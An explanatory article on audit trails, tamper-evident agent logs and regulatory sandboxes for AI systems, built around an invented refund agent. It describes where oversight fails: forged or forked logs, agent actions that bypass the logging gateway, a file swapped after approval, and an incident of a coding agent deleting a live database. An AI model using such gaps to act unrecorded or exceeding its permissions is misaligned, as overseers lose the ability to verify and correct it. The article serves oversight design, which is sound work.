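# Audit trails and regulatory sandboxes for autonomous AI systems: what they can verify and where they fall short

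## What audit trails and regulatory sandboxes are meant to establish

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of a system's actions and decisions that someone else can check later. A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme that lets a firm develop or test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Accountants relied on audit trails long before computers existed, and regulatory sandboxes began in finance. Lawmakers, regulators and software firms now use both to give outsiders some way to oversee AI systems that act without a person approving each step.

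An audit trail records what a system has already done, while a supervised trial in a regulatory sandbox gives some basis for predicting what it will do. When a system has corrected its own mistake, people most want to know whether the correction was right, and neither instrument directly establishes that. A bad correction can easily have a flawless record, as an invented example shows.

### An agent that issues refunds

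Here, an "autonomous" system is one that chooses its own actions, has a component that checks them against rules and allows or blocks them, and corrects some of its faults without human involvement. People may still handle the hard cases.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and may propose a refund. Under the shop's policy, it can issue refunds of up to £100 on its own, needs a supervisor's approval for those between £100 and £500, and cannot issue larger ones.

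The agent runs inside a harness, the software that calls tools for an agent and usually writes its log, so it has no direct access to the payment system. The harness first sends every proposed action to the rule-checker, which returns a policy decision: allow, deny or escalate to a person. A separate monitor checks for faults afterwards. If it finds two equal refunds on the same order within ten minutes, it treats them as a duplicate payment and reverses the second. Duplicates often occur when a payment service times out and the software tries again.

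A customer buys two kettles at £60 each. She writes that her new kettle arrived cracked, then opens the other box and writes again four minutes later because that kettle is cracked too.

| Time | What happens | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The agent proposes an action | Refund £60, order 4471, item arrived cracked |
| 10:02 | The rule-checker makes a policy decision | Allow: below the £100 limit |
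| 10:02 | The payment service pays | £60 sent, with a reference number |
| 10:06 | The agent proposes another action | Refund £60, order 4471, second item arrived cracked |
| 10:06 | The rule-checker makes a policy decision | Allow: below the £100 limit |
| 10:06 | The payment service pays | £60 sent, with a reference number |
| 10:09 | The monitor takes a corrective action | Second £60 reversed under the duplicate rule, no person involved |

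A corrective action stops, undoes or limits a fault or a rule violation. Examples are blocks, rollbacks, suspensions and shutdowns. In this case the monitor applied its rule exactly as written and the log records the time of the reversal to the minute, but the customer is £60 short.

### Five questions about the record

An auditor who asks whether the log is "right" is really asking several things at once, and the answers can come apart.

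Integrity means that nobody has changed the recorded entries since the system wrote them. Someone with enough access can usually still alter a tamper-evident log, even one the vendor calls "immutable", but the change leaves a mismatch that a checker can detect. The operator can also deposit a checkpoint, a short fingerprint of the log, with an outside party, so that a rewritten log no longer matches the fingerprint. These measures protect entries after they are written but don't check whether they are true, so an intact log can still contain a customer's false statement.

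A log is complete if it contains every relevant event. Suppose the agent can also issue store vouchers, through a tool that no engineer connected to the log. If it issues forty, the log lacks forty events but still passes the integrity check, because no entry has changed. The underlying problem is that the harness usually writes the log, and the harness belongs to the operator under audit. One remedy is a second writer, a party or component outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. The shop's bank can be the second writer for payments, since the auditor can match its statement against the log line by line. The bank has no record of the vouchers, though, because they never pass through it.

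Suppose the log is complete and includes an entry from 23:40 the night before, when a contractor's account raised the agent's limit from £100 to £1,000. That change was authorized only if someone entitled to approve it did so. The log identifies the account correctly, but whether the contractor had the right to change the limit depends on a contract or a staff file elsewhere in the company. Authorization is also less direct for autonomous systems than for clerks. The agent issued the 10:02 refund under a rule that somebody had approved earlier, and no person approved the refund itself, so the auditor has to trace it back to the approval of the rule.

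Conformity means that the recorded action complied with the stated policy, and proper authority doesn't guarantee it. A supervisor who may approve refunds of up to £500 could approve £250 on a 45-day-old order, even though the policy allows refunds only within 30 days. A program can easily do much of this checking by rerunning the rules on the recorded actions. But the log must include the inputs the rules need, such as the order date, and the shop must have kept the version of the policy that applied when the refund was approved. Rerunning the same rule-checker also repeats its bugs. If it treated dollars as pounds the first time, it will do so again and report that the results match.

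The last criterion is appropriateness, which means that the action was a justified choice given what was known and what else could have been done. The kettle reversal does well on the earlier criteria. The entries are intact and complete, the head of payments approved the duplicate rule, and the reversal complied with it. Yet the order listed two kettles, the agent's second entry read "second item", and the monitor could have held the payment and asked a person, which would have meant a few hours' delay. The row for 10:09 contains almost none of this. To judge the reversal, the auditor needs the order, the customer's messages, a list of the other steps the monitor could have taken, and some estimate of the drawbacks of each.

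The auditor also needs to know how well the rule works in general. If 98 of every 100 reversals catch a real duplicate, the shop may reasonably keep the rule and fix how it handles two-item orders, even though this reversal was wrong.

An appropriate decision can still have a bad outcome. If the customer had sent convincing photographs of somebody else's broken kettle, paying her would have been justified on the information available, but the shop would still have lost £60. A decision can also be appropriate even if it breaches policy. The supervisor who ignored the 30-day window may have had a customer who spent those weeks in hospital.

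### Trying a system out under a regulator

The first five questions concern the past. The sixth is how the system will behave later. The shop has to decide whether to leave the agent running through December, when orders triple and customers have worked out that small refunds are automatic. It cannot answer this question from October's records, however good they are, so somebody has to test the agent under conditions that resemble December's.

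The regulatory sandbox is one legal setting for such tests. It started at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms. After the Treasury asked whether such a scheme was feasible, the FCA set out a plan in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015). The stated aim was to promote competition by bringing new products to market sooner and at lower cost, with consumer protection built in. The scheme opened for applications in June 2016, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017).

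A firm applying to a sandbox has to show, among other things, that its product is new, that it could benefit consumers and that the firm needs the sandbox to test it. If the regulator accepts the firm, a case officer works out a plan with it, covering the limits of the test, the outcomes to measure, the reports to file and the safeguards for customers. The firm then runs the trial on a limited scale in the real market. At the end, it writes a final report, which the regulator reviews, and decides whether to offer the product more widely. The FCA also requires an exit plan, so that the firm can end the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

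Sandboxes offer only limited legal relief. Under the FCA plan, an unlicensed firm could get a restricted licence that covered only the test. For a licensed firm, the regulator could explain how it interpreted a rule, waive a rule it had the power to waive, or write a letter promising no enforcement action over the test. The letter bound only the regulator, and the firm remained liable to its customers.

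The safeguards can affect what a trial can show. For software that gives investment advice, the FCA proposed that human advisers review each recommendation before any transaction went through, and it later listed this kind of review among the safeguards in its first two rounds of tests. The review protects customers and provides a qualified person's opinion of whether each recommendation is appropriate, which a log alone can't supply. But because the adviser is part of the trial, the results don't establish how the software would perform without one.

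A test environment is a technical setting with limited connections where people try out a system, and it may or may not be part of a regulatory sandbox. The shop could build one in an afternoon, without involving a regulator, by giving its agent a copy of the order database and a payment service that moves no money. The FCA drew this distinction from the start. Alongside its own scheme, it proposed an industry-run "virtual sandbox" where firms would test on public or shared data without entering the real market. This could not harm customers, but firms couldn't observe people who were unaware of the test, and the regulator might see less of what went on.

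Both kinds of sandbox now exist, under confusingly similar names. The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, which reviews 2025, lists a Digital Sandbox, which offers shared data and tools, and a Regulatory Sandbox, which supervises tests in the live market. For AI products, the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* contrasts the Supercharged Sandbox, which provides computing power and synthetic data, with AI Live Testing, which involves real customers.

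In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) classify these settings by the evidence each produces. A simulator produces traces of what the system did in a modelled world, while a regulatory sandbox produces approvals, plans, reports and guidance. Those documents establish that a process took place under supervision, but the paper warns against mistaking participation for technical validation or certification. A sandbox trial may well have included good measurements, but a reader has to examine them to find out.

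### What studies of financial sandboxes measured

More than fifty countries have set up regulatory sandboxes for finance, and the EU AI Act provides for AI sandboxes. The evidence on whether sandboxes work comes mostly from the first one, in Britain, and is mostly about financial outcomes.

In 2017 the FCA reviewed the first year of its sandbox. It had received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms had tested or were testing. Three quarters of the firms in the first group had completed their tests, around 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after the test. The FCA reported that every test had kept to the standard safeguards for consumers, and that one firm had used its exit plan because it attracted too few customers. The review is the regulator's account of its own scheme, and it covers how firms conducted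 the tests, not how customers fared with the products after the restrictions ended.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) is the more careful study. It uses data on the capital that British financial technology firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019, when the sandbox admitted 118 firms in five groups. Because the groups entered at different dates, the researchers could compare firms already inside with firms that would enter later. They also compared participants with similar firms that never took part. In both comparisons, entry was associated with a rise of about 15% in capital raised, or roughly $700,000, and a firm's probability of raising any capital rose by half. The researchers acknowledge that the regulator doesn't pick firms at random, but they found no sign that the groups had followed different trends before entry. The later journal version, *Regulatory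 Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reported better survival and more patents.

The increase in investment is not evidence of safety. Cornelli and colleagues state in their 2020 study that too little time had passed to evaluate effects on consumers or financial stability. The effect on investment was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, and a test period lasts six months, so much of the money probably arrived before investors could read a final report. Cornelli and colleagues interpret admission as a stamp of approval that reassures investors about a firm's quality. Investors can find that approval useful without learning anything about how the product performed in the test.

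The FCA's Regulatory Sandbox has become harder to get into. *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (FCA, 2026) gives 629 applications and 172 acceptances from the sandbox's launch to the end of 2023, compared with 142 applications and 14 acceptances in the year to March 2026, though some of those later decisions may still be pending. By the FCA's count, 31% of the 2025 applications to the sandbox and a sister advice service involved AI.

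### From a trial to a prediction

Singh and colleagues propose a standard form for the claim a trial would have to contain before the shop could rely on it for December. A tester may say that a given system, in a given sandbox, showed a given property over the cases the tester ran, with a stated uncertainty. Any further claim about deployment holds only as far as a list of assumptions justifies it.

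They name six kinds of assumption, and each has a plain meaning for the refund agent:

- Fidelity: the imitation payment service times out as often as the real one.
- Coverage: the test cases included orders for two of the same item.
- Observability: the testers could see reversals as well as refunds.
- Containment: a mistake during the test could cost only a bounded amount.
- Transfer: December's customers write and behave enough like the ones in the test.
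- Governance: somebody with the power to delay the launch reads the results.

Under the proposed "weakest-link" rule, a deployment claim is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Ten thousand simulated refunds don't make up for never having tested an order for two kettles. The proposal includes four worked examples, and a reader can find its reasoning persuasive without accepting the exact scheme.

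Sample size also limits what a trial can establish. Suppose the shop runs a supervised trial of 300 refunds and reviewers find no errors. If the agent's true error rate were 1% and errors were independent, the trial would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The trial therefore can't confidently rule out an error rate just under 1%, which at 10,000 refunds a month would mean nearly 100 wrong decisions. This calculation also assumes that December's refunds resemble those in the trial and that the agent hasn't changed. If the shop switches to a newer model in November, it needs new evidence that the October result still applies.

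## The Agent Flight Recorder: how a tamper-evident log works

The shop with the refund agent keeps its own log, so an employee with access to the database could change an entry without anyone noticing. Cryptographers worked out how to detect such changes decades ago, and in 2026 several groups applied their methods to AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one of these systems, a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. Its cryptography is standard, and the new parts are a log format for agents, a particular combination of protective layers, and tests of what each layer adds.

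In one of the incidents that motivated the work, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. After such an incident, people want to know which command ran, which rule allowed it and whether anyone approved it. The company that holds the log may also be the one most harmed by truthful answers.

### The eight fields of an entry

The recorder intercepts the agent's tool calls and writes an eight-field entry for each one. The last column shows what the shop's log might contain for a £95 refund.

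| Field | What it holds | The £95 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Refund £95 on order 5120 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version | Refund limit: allow, version 14 |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, what they saw and when | None needed |
| Execution | The command that actually ran, with exact parameters | Call to the payment service for £95 |
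| Effects | What changed, or the error that came back | £95 paid, with a reference number |
| Context provenance | The documents and tool results the agent used, and whether the setting was live or a test | Customer's message, order record, live |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent's software and tools | Agent build, payment tool |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None |

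Intent and execution have separate fields because they can differ. If a bug turned a proposed £95 refund into a £950 payment, an auditor could find the error by comparing the two fields. The policy version matters because the shop will change its rules, and a refund allowed under version 14 might need a supervisor's approval under version 15. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy.

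For real deployments, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval field contain a cryptographic signature tied to the specific action, since anyone can type a supervisor's name. The signature identifies who approved the action, but not whether the approval was sensible. Fernandez (2026) notes in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* that, under a similar scheme, a malicious decision with a valid signature still passes verification.

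### Chaining the entries

A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint. The Flight Recorder uses SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long whether the input is a word or a film. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Two programs can also get different fingerprints for the same record if they put its fields in a different order or if one writes 60 as 60.0. The recorder therefore converts every entry to a format that permits only one way of writing it.

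In a hash chain, each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it. In symbols, e_i.prev = H(e_{i−1}), where H is the hash function. Entry 3 contains the fingerprint of entry 2, and entry 2 contains the fingerprint of entry 1, so each new fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.

This example replaces SHA-256 with a toy function that can be computed by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund amount and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the shop's log has four refunds.

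| Entry | Refund | Stored fingerprint of previous entry | Calculation | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £23 | 0 | 7 × 0 + 23 = 23 | 23 |
| 2 | £95 | 23 | 7 × 23 + 95 = 256 | 56 |
| 3 | £41 | 56 | 7 × 56 + 41 = 433 | 33 |
| 4 | £60 | 33 | 7 × 33 + 60 = 291 | 91 |

A clerk now changes entry 2 from £95 to £59. When an auditor recomputes entry 2's fingerprint, the sum is 220 and the fingerprint is 20. Entry 3 still stores the old fingerprint, 56, so verification fails at the link between entries 2 and 3.

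A more careful clerk also writes 20 into entry 3. That changes entry 3's fingerprint to 81, so the check now fails at entry 4, which still stores 33. He writes 81 there too, and the log is consistent again. Entry 4's fingerprint has changed from 91 to 27, but there is no fifth entry that would have stored the 91.

For the same reason, even a careless forger can change the last entry without breaking the chain. Anyone who changes entry 4 from £60 to £16 has no links to repair, because no later entry stores its fingerprint. Entries can also be deleted from the end. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in their paper on *BioFirewall*, a system that screens AI-generated genome-editing plans, point out that if a valid chain is cut short at any point, what remains is still a valid chain. If the clerk deletes entries 3 and 4, the log looks as if it never had more than two.

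(In the toy version, a refund of £195 has the same fingerprint as one of £95, which is a good reason not to use it.)

### One fingerprint for a whole batch

The recorder also groups entries into batches, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call epochs, and uses a Merkle tree to compute one fingerprint for each batch. It combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains, the Merkle root. Suppose a batch has four entries with fingerprints 23, 56, 33 and 91, and the toy rule for combining two values is to multiply the left one by 7, add the right one and keep the last two digits. Then 23 and 56 give 17, 33 and 91 give 22, and 17 and 22 give a root of 41.

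Once the recorder has closed the batch, the last entry can no longer be changed without detection. If the clerk changes entry 4 to £16, its fingerprint becomes 47 and the root becomes 97, which doesn't match the stored 41.

A Merkle tree also lets the shop prove that one entry belongs to the log using only a few extra numbers. To prove that the £41 refund is in the batch, the shop gives the auditor entry 3 and two numbers, 91 and 17. The auditor computes entry 3's fingerprint, 33, combines it with 91 to get 22, then combines 17 with 22 to get the root, 41. She has checked the entry without seeing the other three refunds. The extra numbers are called an inclusion proof. A batch of 100 entries needs seven of them, and a batch of a million needs only twenty.

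The recorder then links each batch to the one before it:

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t−1})

Here M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, R_{t−1} is the previous batch's epoch root, and the two bars mean that the recorder joins the values end to end before hashing them. The first batch has no predecessor, so the recorder uses a string of zeros as the previous root. With the toy rule, the first epoch root is 7 × 41 + 0 = 287, which reduces to 87. If someone deletes an entire batch, the next epoch root no longer follows from any root the auditor has.

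The chain and the trees cover only fingerprints and a few details, such as the time and the tool's name. The recorder can encrypt the full content of each entry and store it elsewhere. The auditor can then confirm that an entry is unaltered without reading the customer's message. If she needs to read three entries out of a thousand, the shop can give her the keys to those three.

### Leaving a checkpoint outside

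The shop keeps all of these records on its own computers, so the careful clerk can recompute the trees as easily as the chains. Once the clerk has changed entry 2 to £59 and repaired every link, the Merkle root is 61, the epoch root is 27, and every file in the shop is consistent with them. The shop can make such changes detectable by depositing the epoch root with an outside party as a checkpoint, which engineers call anchoring. If it had deposited the original epoch root, 87, the night before, an auditor who recomputed the log would get 27 and know that someone had rewritten it.

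The Flight Recorder posts its checkpoints to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single party can easily rewrite it. Each time, it sends only a 32-byte epoch root and a pointer to the previous one, so no customer data leaves the shop. The blockchain adds the time and the sender's address.

A checkpoint can be stored in several places, and a blockchain is often not the best one. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that a company that only wants to audit itself can use a hash chain on storage that doesn't permit overwriting. Two firms that already agree on an auditor may find a time-stamping service cheaper and simpler. The case for a blockchain is strongest when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the maker of an open-source agent log says that asking customers to trust a vendor's own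 logs "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". He plans to sell a hosted witness service, which could be a commercial alternative to a blockchain.

A checkpoint is a number that proves a particular log existed by a particular time. The auditor can't recover the log's entries from it, so if the shop loses them or refuses to hand them over, she can prove only that they existed.

### Where the method comes from

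In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) addressed the simpler problem of certifying when a digital file was created or last changed, given that such files are easy to modify. They proposed time-stamping the data instead of the medium by linking the fingerprints, or hashes, of successive documents. They aimed to make back-dating infeasible even if the time-stamping service colluded with the forger. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the current hash circled in the *New York Times*. The newspaper served as a checkpoint, because a forger who changed the earlier history would also have had to alter the copies in every library.

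*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to prevent an intruder who takes over a computer from secretly altering log entries written before the takeover. It can't guarantee that entries written afterward are true. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) shows how to use trees to produce short proofs that a log contains an entry and that a newer version of a log extends an older one. Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, uses such logs to publish the certificates that browsers across the web rely on to check a website's identity. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates she never requested.

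Agent software has been slow to adopt any of this. In *NovaFabric*, which describes another tamper-evident recorder for agents, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven popular tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that offered cryptographic protection against changes to stored records. He had some interest in finding a gap because he was building an alternative, but the documentation is public and anyone can check it.

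### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five versions of their system, each with one more layer than the last. A program simulated an agent's actions, generating up to 10,000 tool calls at a time. For each type of attack, the researchers tampered with a 10,000-entry log at eight positions spread through the interior and at the last two entries.

| Attack | Plain log | Eight-field format | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
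|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap the order | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The checker raised no false alarms. The 90% in the first two rows means it detected tampering at nine positions out of ten, missing only the final entry. With Merkle trees, it caught that one too, partly because 10,000 entries fill exactly 100 batches of 100, so the final entry was already in a closed batch. In a log that stopped at entry 10,050, the last entry would remain exposed until the recorder closed the next batch.

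A fork is a second version of the log that matches the first up to some point and then diverges. An operator could show one version to its customer and the other to its regulator, and both would pass every internal check. The careful clerk's repaired log is also a fork. The edits in the first row left the later links unrepaired, so the fork row better shows what a competent forger could do undetected. In that row, every layer except anchoring fails to detect the forgery.

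The percentages come from single runs with fixed inputs, and no human attacker tried to beat the system, so they are best read as a check that the software behaves as designed. The researchers also didn't test other forms of anchoring, such as signed time-stamps, so the results can't show that a blockchain works better than those.

The abstract's figures of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event are totals. Plain logging on the same machine took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the recorder added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Both are negligible compared with a call to a payment service. Roughly one event in a hundred took far longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing a batch and signing its checkpoint. The researchers also replayed records of five real software-repair tasks by SWE-agent, a coding agent, and measured about 14 extra microseconds per event.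 Those records contained only 38 events in total and no approvals or delegations.

Anchoring costs a projected $2.30 per 100,000 events, with one checkpoint per 100 events. The researchers measured the computing work in 100 real deposits on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices for a low-cost blockchain. At their assumed prices for Ethereum's main network, the same deposits would cost $6,885. Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer entries without a checkpoint. If an agent performs one action a second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of entries without a checkpoint. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds but raise the price to $22.95.

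The eight fields also helped with investigation. In one simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for the relevant rule check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a lookup on the policy field returned only the correct entry. This advantage comes from the structured fields, so an ordinary database with the same columns and no cryptography would presumably do just as well.

### A draft standard for agents' logs

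If every vendor uses its own format, auditors need new tools for each one. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. It first appeared in March 2026 and was revised in August.

The draft uses the same kind of hash chain as the Flight Recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues fault its March version for lacking Merkle trees, blockchain anchoring, a way to disclose entries selectively and an evaluation. The August revision adds time-stamps from an outside authority, and the draft advises operators to store each session's final fingerprint in a separate system. Neither is mandatory, so a company could follow the draft exactly and still have no checkpoint outside its own control.

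The most useful addition is a rule about timing. Sharif requires software to record a denial or an escalation before the action could run, because an entry written afterwards can't show that a rule-checker examined the action first. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, the draft requires a record before every payment and expects a second one afterwards. The Flight Recorder instead puts the verdict and the effects in a single entry, which it can complete only once the action is over. Under the draft, the recording software labels each entry as "before" or "after", so a dishonest operator could mislabel entries without being caught unless an outside time-stamp contradicts the label.

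For agents with stronger identity checks, the draft also recommends a recorder independent of the agent, such as a gateway that the agent's requests pass through. This prevents the agent from editing its own record, but the gateway may still belong to the company under audit.

When a customer invokes her right to erasure, the Agent Flight Recorder replaces the entry with a "tombstone" and sets the outcome to "success", whatever it was before. The log would then no longer show that a blocked payment had been blocked. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents with its own hash-chained log, handles erasure better. It clears the encrypted content, keeps the decision and adds the erasure to the chain as a new event. The links still match because the chain never covered the encrypted content directly.

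### Recomputing a policy decision

So far the auditor can check that the "allow" for the £95 refund is the verdict the recorder originally wrote. She can also check whether it was the verdict the policy required, by recomputing it. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, expresses the idea as a formula:

d = Eval(A, P, S)

A is the proposed action, P is the exact version of the policy, S is the set of facts the policy used, and d is the verdict. A deterministic policy always gives the same verdict for the same three inputs, so anyone who has them can replay the decision.

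Suppose version 14 of the shop's policy allows refunds of up to £100 on orders no more than 30 days old. The log contains an "allow" for £95 on a 12-day-old order. The auditor runs version 14 on those inputs and also gets "allow". If the log had instead contained an "allow" for a 40-day-old order, she would get "deny" and know that either the entry was false or the rule-checker had not applied its own rule.

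She does not have to run the agent again. A language model can respond differently to the same message, so a second run might propose a different refund or none at all. Replaying a whole run is also hard in practice. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried it with stored model responses in place of a live model, eight of the ten workloads that used tools did not finish, because his system had no stored responses to substitute for the tools.

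According to *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), replay requires a record only of the facts on which the decision depended. The Flight Recorder stores the proposed action and the policy version, but none of its eight fields is a full copy of what the rule-checker consulted, so the shop would have to make sure the order date was preserved. The IETF draft forbids raw inputs in the log, which stores their fingerprints instead, so the operator must keep the originals elsewhere. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a replay tool that flags missing evidence and policy changes, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a failed replay for a confirmed one.

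Replay also works with a policy the shop has not adopted yet. If the managers are considering an £80 limit, they can run October's refunds through it and count how many would have gone to a supervisor, without affecting any actual refunds.

A successful replay proves that the recorded verdict follows from the stated rule and the recorded facts. *Faramesh* acknowledges that a replay doesn't prove the payment service carried out the verdict. It also doesn't prove the facts were true. If the order database had the wrong date, the auditor would use the same wrong date and get the same wrong answer.

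*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for false inputs, in which separate authorities sign the facts before the agent may act. In its medical example, an agent can't prescribe a controlled drug until a patient-records system, a drug-interaction service and a licence registry have each signed a statement for that specific prescription. This makes it much harder for the agent or its operator to invent facts. But the paper acknowledges that a signature shows only who made the statement, so a registry whose record is outdated will still sign it.

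Replay also doesn't test whether the rule is good. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves that judgment to the organization that writes the policy. An auditor could replay the monitor's decision on the two cracked kettles and get "reverse" every time, even though that decision leaves the customer £60 short.

### Where the protection stops

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept a limit that Schneier and Kelsey described in 1999. If an intruder takes over the computer that runs the recorder, nobody can trust the entries written afterwards, because fabricated entries can still have correct links, correct Merkle roots and punctual checkpoints. The intruder can also rewrite any entries made since the last checkpoint. An operator can deliberately lengthen this unprotected period by delaying its checkpoint deposits, unless someone outside is watching for them. To detect entries deleted from the end of the log after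 a break-in, the auditor needs a copy from another machine.

An operator that intends to deceive can write false entries from the first day. Seyedkazemi Ardebili says his own system, which digitally signs each record, has the same limit, because whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

The Flight Recorder explicitly does not aim to record every action. It misses any action that bypasses the gateway, as happened with the shop's forty vouchers. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest making bypasses harder by running the gateway on hardware that can prove to an outsider which software it is running, but they have not built this.

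## Can an outsider check an agent's own log? A proof and an experiment

Even a recorder like the one Bindschaedler and colleagues built can miss actions, so an auditor checking whether the shop's agent ever exceeded its refund limit must also consider unlogged refunds. Two papers from 2026 examine what she can learn from the agent's own log. One proves that, under stated assumptions, such a log can never confirm that an agent always followed a policy. In the other, researchers falsified agents' records and measured who noticed.

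### What makes a claim checkable

Companies make promises about their agents in documentation and sales answers, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check such a sentence until the company has specified four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
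- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for getting from those records to a verdict.

The company has to specify all four before anyone reads the records. "Our agent is safe" fails on the first. The method comes from financial auditing, where accountants check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they take a job. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would show whether a particular claim is true.

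An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one real action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record she was missing. When the possible violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, she can call it a violation only if the log that should contain the approval is complete for the relevant period.

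The "undecidable" verdict comes from an earlier framework for judging single actions, set out in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that if a log's format omits one field, such as the order date, a whole class of policies can become impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to six claims that companies often make.

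| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Run records that match the documented model, tools and controls | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | A two-way match with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
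| A person approves every external transmission | A separate server's record of a person's approval for each action and its details | What the person understood |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, applied to the records above | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | A checkpoint held elsewhere, plus a record the agent doesn't write | Whether the log is tamper-proof, and events outside both records |
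| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions | Results for each data source, compared with a trivial method | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

The last row matters because a method can get a respectable score while doing little better than flagging everything. On the researchers' own test, a set of rules for spotting excessive permissions scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, while flagging everything scored 0.601.

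### One claim and three logs

Zhao and colleagues' main example, like the refund shop, is invented. A firm has an agent that can read one client folder, summarize it and email documents. Under the firm's policy, P-7, every email that sends an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant. A grant is a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. The firm claims that every such email its agent sent in March 2026 complied with version 3 of this policy. This claim is narrower than "a person approves every external email" because the policy doesn't cover emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

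Three systems keep the records. The agent writes its own signed, hash-chained log, but nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint of it. A separate authorization server issues permissions and logs each one. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, logs deliveries and computes each attachment's fingerprint itself.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Gateway's log | Finding |
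|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | Approval at 10:02:11 for this recipient and file | Delivery at 10:02:15, same recipient and file | Complied |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, no grant | Complete, with no grant that covers it | Delivery to an outside address, same file | Violation |
| tx-31 | No grant | Lost for that hour | Doesn't record grants | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

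The second email alone contradicts the claim about March. The first complied, but one compliant email is weak evidence about a whole month. Even if tx-23 had never existed, the auditor would have had to match every March delivery to a grant before calling the claim supported.

The server's records for the hour around tx-31 disappeared when the firm moved its storage. A valid grant may have been among them, so reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor reports the lost records as a separate failing.

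The agent's log lists three emails and passes every integrity check, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. Without the gateway's log, the auditor wouldn't have known about the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route that its own log doesn't cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have sent it from the same account, and because the claim covers only the agent's emails, the auditor can't yet call it a violation. The firm could settle such cases in future by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

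### A confirmation and an authorization

Before tx-23 went out, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's name. The agent's own interface wrote that entry, so the evidence of human supervision comes from the system under audit, even though the firm might reasonably count it as approval. The confirmation also contains only a name and a time, with nothing to tie it to this recipient and this file.

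For tx-19, by contrast, the user approved one recipient and one attachment fingerprint through the authorization server, which logged the approval and issued a signed grant. When the agent sent the email, the gateway computed the attachment's fingerprint itself. If the agent had swapped the file after the approval, the two fingerprints would have differed. Accountants use a similar control when they have one person approve a payment and another make it.

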